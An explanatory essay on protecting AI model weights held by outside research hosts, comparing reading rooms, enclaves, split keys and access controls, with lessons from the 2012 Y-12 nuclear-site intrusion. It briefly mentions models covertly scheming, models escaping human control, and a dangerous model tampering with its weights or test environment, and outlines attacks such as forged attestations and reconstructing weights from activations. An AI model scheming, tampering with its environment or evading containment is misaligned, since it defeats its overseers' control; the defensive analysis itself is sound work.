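Most of the US stock of highly enriched uranium is at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 2010 Y-12 opened a storage building, which cost $549 million according to Scientific American's *New U.S. storage depot for the highly enriched uranium in nuclear weapons*. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010) reported that the building would hold all the uranium then stored in several places around the plant, with room for about 12,000 cans and a similar number of drums. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it also takes material from other American sites and from abroad.

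The building is about 145 metres long and 90 metres wide, with walls, floors and a roof of reinforced concrete. It stands on nine metres of concrete attached to the bedrock. According to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility*, the building can withstand floods, lightning, a distant magnitude 7.7 earthquake, winds of 320 kilometres an hour and the impact of a small aircraft. Guards can see in every direction from towers at the corners.

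Moving uranium out of older buildings saves money because the emptied buildings no longer need the strictest protection. Y-12 National Security Complex (2006) announced that it had emptied one wartime production building of more than 600 items. It said the move had already saved $17 million in temporary security upgrades and would avoid about $137 million in security costs by 2018, when a new processing plant was due to open.

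In June 2026 the department finished a larger project of this kind, which removed about 70 acres from Y-12's high-security area. The area had previously covered about 150 acres, according to Exchange Monitor. NNSA's *The West End Protected Area Reduction Project is Complete* (2026) projects savings of $300 million to $500 million. Both savings estimates come from the organisations responsible for the work.

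The department won't get the full savings until it has emptied the last of the old buildings. The new processing plant has been delayed from 2018 to 2034, and its estimated cost has reached $10.35 billion, according to GAO. Until it opens, Y-12 has to keep using a building from 1945, which will cost about $463 million to operate safely until 2035.

A developer that sends a copy of its weights to a research host does not save money this way, because it still has to guard the original. The host's entire security budget is an extra cost, unless the host replaces other research sites that would have needed their own budgets.

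### Three peace activists at the outer wall

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences around the storage building. They defaced the outer wall and beat on it with a hammer. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article from the American watchdog group POGO, says they stayed, singing and chanting, until a single guard came to investigate 20 minutes later.

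The main account of the Y-12 breach is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). Several alarms had gone off. One guard inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules didn't allow for this purpose, and missed the activists, although they were in the picture. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning.

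The guard who drove to the scene didn't notice the activists until they walked up to the vehicle to surrender. The guard didn't draw a weapon or secure the area, and let the activists wander around and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor eventually arrived and took control.

A fixed camera covering the place where the intruders got in had been broken for about six months. Another device would probably have detected them as soon as they entered the security zone, but part of it was also broken. Nobody knew how long that part had been broken, because the plant's tests checked only that the device was sending a signal, not that all its functions worked.

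Y-12 classified cameras as less than critical, so repairs could wait, while Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, gave them the higher rating. Y-12's maintenance staff also had to install new equipment for an $85 million security upgrade without extra workers, so the backlog of repairs to existing equipment grew.

The activists never got inside the building or reached any uranium. The intrusion shows that the plant was bad at detecting and stopping people at its fences, but it is weak evidence of how well the walls, doors and inner defences would have held against thieves with explosives.

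### How confidence weakened the outer defences

Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year, yet some of the failures could have been prevented by looking out of a window, which is free, or by fixing a camera, which costs very little compared with a fortified building.

Officials disagreed about why the building lacked an extra barrier that protected other parts of the site. Some blamed the budget, but one said the building was already secure enough without it. The inspector general thought the barrier would have made the intrusion harder and might have prevented it. A research host could make the same mistake if its managers trusted the hardware limit on outgoing data so much that they neglected the alarms around it.

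Divided responsibility made things worse. One contractor maintained the security equipment while another employed the guards. Federal officials told the inspector general that they couldn't order repairs as long as the contractor had a temporary substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look. Federal and contractor officials received a daily list of faulty equipment, but neither group worked out how the faults together affected the plant's security.

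Reports to Washington had been positive since at least 2010, and senior officials considered Y-12 one of the better sites. The inspector general concluded that this confidence "was unjustified" and might have led to complacency.

False alarms probably contributed too. If a research host had 20 false alarms a day and one real intrusion every ten years, its staff would deal with about 73,000 false alarms for each real intrusion. Even well-paid staff would find it hard to keep taking every alarm seriously. Reducing false alarms may therefore help more than buying another sensor.

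Y-12 stopped operations for two weeks after the intrusion. It reclassified its cameras as critical within a day and started repairing them, although one failed again within days. It also worked to reduce false alarms, installed more barriers, cancelled a plan to cut 70 guard jobs and put the guards under the same contractor as the equipment. In *Y-12 cameras weren’t working, guards failed to react, federal letter says*, Huotari (2012) reports that the intrusion also led to personnel changes.

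The improvements were uneven. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that, during a follow-up inspection, an inspector found a copy of a guard test in a patrol vehicle the day before the guards were due to take it. The office had already reported in 2004 that two members of the guard force saw computer simulations of a performance test in advance, and it had heard of similar cheating going back to the mid-1980s. In 2017 GAO found that fences, alarms and sensors at many of the department's nuclear facilities were out of date and needed extensive maintenance.

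A good test result is weak evidence of good security if the people being tested might know the plan in advance. Developers who keep weights at a shared host would learn more by hiring their own attackers to test the host without warning.

None of this makes a strong case against consolidation. Before 2010, Y-12 kept its uranium in several places on its site, and there is no reason to think the guards would have been more alert with more buildings to watch. If each of five research hosts had its own cameras, alarms and backlog of repairs, at least one host's equipment would probably be in bad condition at any given time. But a break-in at that host would expose only one developer's model.

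### Which other copies a host could replace

Consolidation reduced the danger from smallpox because most of the other known stocks ceased to exist, whereas depositing model weights for research adds a copy to the one the developer keeps. If five developers each use a separate host, there are ten places to guard. Sharing a host reduces that to six, because the five hosts become one but the developers' own five sites remain.

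If the models are close substitutes, having fewer places to guard is an advantage, but a modest one compared with cutting the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus from 75 to two.

A shared host is more likely to reduce the risk of theft when it replaces copies that developers have already given to individual researchers. Suppose 20 research groups each have a copy of some model, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 18%. If all 20 groups delete their copies and work at a shared host with a 2% yearly risk, the chance of a theft from a research site falls to 2%, though a thief at the host could take every model.

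Some groups might forget a copy or deliberately keep one. If three of them do, the chance of at least one theft is 4.9%, still much lower than the 18% before the move. The move would raise the risk only if at least 18 of the 20 groups still had copies.

But nobody could easily check how many groups had deleted their copies. A group could delete a model in front of an inspector and keep an identical copy on a disk at home. That disk would be harder to find than the Maryland vials, which sat in a room where somebody would eventually find them. It would be much safer for developers to set up the host before they hand out any copies, because then they wouldn't have to rely on 20 promises to delete them.

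Unlike moving uranium, moving weights can also create extra copies. When the Energy Department sends a drum of uranium to another site, the first site no longer has it, but a copied file stays where it was until someone deletes it. The transfer may leave more copies in back-ups and temporary storage. A host could therefore add copies by accident each time it received a new model.

A uranium thief has to carry the metal away, so an inventory will show that some is missing, but only if somebody knows how much there should be. The Energy Department's planners initially lacked good figures for their own sites, and nobody would have noticed the theft of the forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland.

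Smallpox virus is more like model weights than uranium is, because a thief could take a trace, grow more of it elsewhere and leave the vial apparently untouched. Counting vials would not reveal that theft, so a laboratory also needs to know who has handled them. The CDC keeps a database that tracks the use of its samples. A research host would need a similar record of every person and program that had read the weights, because counting the files would not reveal that someone had copied them.

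## Designs for a research host that limit what one break-in can take

A record of everyone who has read the weights can help a host trace a theft, but it can't undo the theft. A host can also limit how much a thief can take. One way to compare designs is to assume that a break-in has succeeded, perhaps through a stolen password or a bribed technician, and ask which models the thief can now run.

### Inviting researchers to the developer

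Researchers could work at the developer's offices or connect to its systems from a computer the developer controls. Neither arrangement creates an extra copy of the weights. A dishonest researcher could steal only that developer's models, but would also be close to its training code and unreleased work.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish want AI companies to borrow physical security methods from fields such as nuclear energy. They suggest locked-down laptops for this kind of work. The laptop has a screen and a keyboard but no way to attach a disk or a printer, and its only function is to connect to the developer's research system. The developer can lock the laptop remotely after detecting unusual activity. Copying a one-terabyte model from the screen at 10 kilobytes a second would take more than three years.

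The developer also has material that a host with only the finished weights would lack. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to judge the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Apollo, which evaluates models itself, also wants outsiders to examine versions saved during training, the training data and the reward signals. If a host stored all of this, a thief could take much of the information about how the model was trained along with the model itself, so this work should probably be done at the developer.

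The developer would still decide who gets in, though, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access as highly limited.

### A guarded reading room

Volkov and colleagues also propose letting auditors work with the weights in the kind of secure room intelligence agencies use. Besides the LLaMA leak, they had in mind a January 2024 leak from the French company Mistral. Mistral had reportedly shared a model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them released it.

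In one design, auditors could do whatever they like with the model but could not carry devices in or out of the facility, as in the sealed room that RAND allows researchers at SL3. Armed guards would protect the facility, and staff would regularly search it for hidden devices.

Volkov and colleagues think such rooms offer a lot of security for little investment, but they leave the cost analysis for later. They also don't know whether working in one would cut an auditor's output by 20% or by a factor of ten. The room would also need enough chips to run a leading model, and these may cost more than the walls and guards.

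A visitor who smuggles out a disk can take anything the room's computers can read. That could be all five models if they are on one system, but only one if staff load just the model under study. The room does little to stop its own administrators, who can read the weights whenever they maintain the machines.

Volkov and colleagues suggest putting rooms in universities and cities with many AI researchers. Rooms that each kept their own copies of the weights would amount to separate hosts, but if they all connected to one central store, a thief who broke into it could take everything, however secure the rooms were.

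### Readable or encrypted weights at a neutral host

*TRUCE* (2024), a paper about testing models without exposing the test questions, describes two kinds of outside host. One is a trusted third party that everyone relies on to keep the weights private. This host may encrypt its disks, but it holds the keys, so a thief who gains full control of its systems can read every model.

In the other kind, the developer encrypts its weights so that only special hardware can decrypt them. A thief who copies the host's disks can't use the files without the key.

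| Design, with five developers | Thief copies the stored files | Thief controls the computers during a study |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | One developer's models | One developer's models |
| Reading room | Every model stored there | Every model the room's computers can read |
| Neutral host, readable weights | Up to five models | Up to five models |
| Neutral host, encrypted weights | Nothing usable | Nothing, unless the thief also defeats the hardware or the approved software |

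The encrypted design looks much the best for a shared host, but its advantage depends on the exception in the last cell.

### How hardware can hide weights from its owner

A computer has to decrypt a model to run it, and an administrator can then normally read the weights from the computer's memory. Confidential computing prevents this with processors that encrypt a protected part of the memory, called an enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the process, which works roughly like this:

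1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates a short fingerprint of it. Changing one line of the software would change the fingerprint.
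4. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprints. This is the attestation.
5. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has approved. It also requires the report to include a random number it has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old report.
6. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

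The host can switch the machine off but can't read its contents. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the processor's manufacturer would have to collude to read them.

A fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved software lets an administrator log in and copy files, the weights will be exposed even though the attestation is valid. So the developer, or somebody it trusts, has to inspect the source code, rebuild the software from it and check that the rebuilt software's fingerprint matches the attested one.

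Inspection is harder when the code is secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting a party hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This stops hidden code from sending the weights out directly, but a researcher could still put pieces of them in the results, so the host also needs to check and limit what comes out.

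Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also contain a dangerous model, because any change it made to its weights or test environment would alter the fingerprint and halt the machine. This seems optimistic, since the machine takes the fingerprint as the software loads, and a change the model makes later may not alter it.

### Splitting the key

If a host stores encrypted weights, somebody has to keep the key. Split-key control divides the key among different parties, so a thief has to break into more than one of them to get it.

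The simplest version uses addition. Suppose the key is the single digit 7. The developer picks and keeps a random digit, say 9, and gives the host 8. The two digits add up to 17, and dropping the ten leaves 7. A thief who steals only the 8 learns nothing about the key, because all ten possible keys are still equally likely. A real key is about 77 digits long, and the parties can split each digit in the same way.

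If either party loses its part, however, nobody can open the file. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method in 1979. Suppose the key is 5, and the developer draws the line y = 5 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 5. The developer keeps the point (1, 8), the host gets (2, 11) and an independent trustee gets (3, 14). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 5. One point isn't enough, because it lies on many different lines. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round, like the digits above, so that a single point gives no hint at all.)

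Each party should send its part of the key only to an enclave whose attestation it has checked. If the parties instead send their parts to an administrator who assembles the key, a thief can get the whole key by stealing from the administrator alone.

The choice between two and three parties also affects who controls the research. With two, the developer can block any study by withholding its part, whereas with three, the host and the trustee could open a model without the developer's consent. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that in the systems their paper studied, developers could approve or reject every research question, and suggest that laws could require companies to allow important research. A three-way split would provide some technical means of enforcing such a law, but fewer developers might volunteer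 their weights.

Splitting the key protects a stored model much better than a running one. Once the enclave has decrypted the weights, a thief who controls the approved software doesn't need the key, just as Binance's attackers apparently didn't need its private keys.

A host could go further and store no weights between studies. The developer would send them at the start of each study, and the enclave would erase them at the end. A one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to arrive over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A thief who broke in between studies would find no weights, but the host would need a fast outside connection, which the SL5 draft standard wouldn't allow.

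### From GPT-2 to a closed Gemini model

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with nothing secret in it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's private ones, and five rows of a public biology dataset as test data. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, in Microsoft's cloud.

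Both sides reviewed and signed the code before it ran. After the run, the enclave shut down and removed any remaining data. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Nearly all of that time was spent reaching agreement, since moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds.

Google announced the first such test of a closed model on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it double-blind because the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the test questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with unused questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI tests. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.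 Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

Evaluators need to keep their questions secret because a developer that sees them could train its model on them, even by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI could decrypt and grade its own results in the Gemini test.

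The Gemini test improved on the earlier trial, which had not protected any confidential material, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges. But the Gemini test is weak evidence about a neutral host, because the enclave was in Google's own cloud, so Google never had to trust an outsider with the weights.

Trask and colleagues also list several gaps. Google's services signed and verified the attestation. The team couldn't run Gemini with open-source components alone, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders couldn't fully rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint. These gaps mattered more to AVERI, whose questions were on Google's machines, than to Google, but at a neutral host similar gaps would matter to every developer.

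Scaling to large models is another problem. The Gemini test used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a one-terabyte model would need at least 13. The enclave itself slows the chips by less than 5%, but after the GPT-2 trial, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about the model. Their warning suggests that some research remained, although Beers and Toner thought the basic research problems were already solved and that scaling up was mainly an engineering job.

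*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds that the facilities in use are less secure than they could be.

### A proposed facility for looking inside models

The evaluators in both trials asked a model questions without examining its activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a facility for studying models' internals. The facility would run models in enclaves and give researchers a standard interface that reports internal measurements without revealing the raw weights. A controlled exit would limit how much information anyone could take out.

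Limiting how much data can leave the host is probably more important than hiding the weights, because researchers can sometimes calculate weights from activations. A simple layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Someone who recorded the inputs and outputs for 10,000 suitable examples could solve for all the weights. But the outputs alone would come to 100 million numbers, as many as there are weights. A limit low enough to stop someone from copying out the weights would therefore also stop them from copying out the data needed to reconstruct the weights this way.

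The ICML paper describes three ways to set up the facility that distribute trust differently, to persuade as many developers as possible to take part. Who runs the enclaves also affects what a thief can get. If each developer runs its own, an attack on one company's systems reaches only that company's models. But if a neutral host runs them all, one flaw in its approved software could expose every model in use, even if every developer holds part of its own key.

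According to the paper, the confidential computing hardware is ready for production use. The new part, the measuring interface, is only a design and still has to be built and tested. The paper recommends starting with a small pilot facility.

### When the hardware or the cryptography fails

The hardware does not seem ready for a facility that spies would want to rob. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. It worked against the Intel technology that Google later used for the Gemini test. The attacker needed physical access to the machine, but not the manufacturer's help. Trask and colleagues' claim that even physical inspection of the memory would reveal nothing readable is therefore too strong.

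An attacker with a processor's signing key can also forge attestations, and a developer that believed one might send its weights to the attacker. Developers can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from specific processors they know are inside the host.

Confidential computing therefore defends well against a remote intruder or an ordinary administrator, but it is a poor substitute for guards. The need for guards slightly favours a shared host, which can watch its machines more closely than several small hosts can. But a technician who could get near one developer's machines might also get near those of the other four.

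The cryptography may fail too. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned before.

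An encrypted host relies on cryptography to send weights, store them and sign attestations. A thief who could break the cryptography protecting deliveries might need to record only one to steal a model, and attestation would prove nothing if a thief could forge the manufacturer's signature. A new host should use the post-quantum standards from the start, but it can't easily change a signing method built into its processors, so it may have to wait for new processors.

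Separate hosts wouldn't avoid this problem, because they would probably use the same standards and buy processors from the same few manufacturers. A reading room with no outside connection depends less on cryptography, because a thief has to get inside to reach any encrypted data.

### Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts

Researchers need accounts, and a thief who takes over an account can get whatever its owner could use. Hurel and colleagues rated how dangerous different kinds of access are in a risk matrix. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

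| What the outsider can use | Model theft | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | High | High |

The ratings come from a Google-supported project that drew on research, public incidents and expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The omission of leftover read access is odd, because a former visitor who can still read the weights could copy them at any time. A research host should treat such access as a high risk too.

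Forgotten accounts can soon outnumber current ones. Suppose a host admits 60 researchers a year for three months each, so about 15 work there at any time. If staff forget to close 10% of the accounts, 18 that nobody should be using will be open after three years. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, regular checks for dormant accounts, and a checklist to follow when people leave. They also recommend physical security keys, which are much harder to steal remotely than passwords.

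These designs don't help if the weak point is a supplier. Hurel and colleagues describe a 2025 attack on users of Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft. Thieves stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' Salesforce accounts, then used them to take large amounts of data. A scheduling tool with access to every developer's area would create the same danger at a research host.

### Giving each developer its own area

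A host can limit how many developers' weights one break-in can take by giving each developer separate keys, machines, rooms and staff, but each separation reduces the savings from sharing.

| Each developer has its own | What this helps to contain | What the host gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keys, stored apart | A stolen key | Very little money, some convenience |
| Processors and storage | Harmful code from a study of another model | Chips sit idle between studies |
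| Locked room | A visitor or technician who gets near the machines | Floor space and shared escorts |
| Administrators | A bribed or careless employee | Much of the saving on skilled staff |

Separate keys for each developer cost so little that a host has no good reason to use shared ones. Separate administrators are expensive, but the host could use them only for the few jobs that allow someone to change the approved software or open a rack. Guards and network monitors can serve every developer without being able to read any weights.

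The invented spending curve from the section on a single Western AI project gives a rough idea of when separating the models is worth the money. On that curve, a host that spends $190 million a year has a 2% yearly risk of a break-in. Without internal barriers, each break-in takes all five models, so an average of 0.1 models are stolen a year. If the host spends $60 million of the same budget on barriers, the yearly risk of a break-in rises to 2.9%. But if three quarters of intruders then get only one model and the rest get all five, the average falls to 0.057 models a year, and the yearly chance of losing all five falls from 2% to 0.7%.

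If the barriers stop only a quarter of intruders, the average rises to 0.114, and the host would have been better off spending the money on its outer defences. Developers should therefore ask for evidence that the barriers work. For instance, the host could give hired attackers full control of one area and see whether they can reach the others.

Some parts are hard to separate however much the host spends. The lowest layers of software in a processor are secret, and Trask and colleagues note that they are identical for every customer. This uniformity stops a host from secretly giving one developer a weaker version, but one flaw could expose every developer. Using AMD processors for two developers and Intel processors for the other three would limit the damage from a flaw in either brand. The host would have to maintain and inspect two sets of software, though, and all five developers might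 still depend on Nvidia's AI chips.

### Keeping fewer models for less time

A host can limit what one break-in can take by keeping each model on site for only part of the year. If each of five models spends three months a year there, an average of 1.25 are present at any time instead of five, so a thief who gets in on a random night and copies everything takes a quarter as much on average. The host would have to stagger the visits, though, because a patient thief could wait for a period when all five were present. It could allow at most two models at a time and still give each of the five its three months.

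Encryption makes it easier to delete a model completely when a study ends. If nobody has ever stored a readable copy, the parties can destroy enough parts of the key to make every encrypted copy useless, including any that staff have forgotten. They should do this first for any version that researchers have retrained to remove its safeguards, because such a version would be more dangerous than the original if stolen.

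Accepting only older models would further reduce what a thief could gain. Even in hacking ability, freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only six to seven months, so a model that reached the facility more than seven months after its release would usually offer a thief little. But millions of people might already have been using it by the time outsiders could examine it closely.

### Research that doesn't fit in an enclave

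Joint approval of every run would slow down exploration, much as the SL5 draft's code checks would. If each change took as long to approve as the GPT-2 run, an experiment that needed 30 rounds would take about 14 hours of joint calls. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing speed. A standard interface could speed up approval, but only for measurements its designers had anticipated.

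Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access to models, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about whether a model could escape human control. Rules that keep researchers from looking inside a model would leave much of that problem unsolved, however well they protected the weights.

A host could ease the conflict by setting access according to a model's age. Researchers could explore older models freely in a guarded reading room, then submit finished experiments to run on newer models in enclaves. The room and the enclaves would need separate networks, staff and keys. A thief who broke into the reading room would then get readable weights, but only for models that had already lost most of their value.
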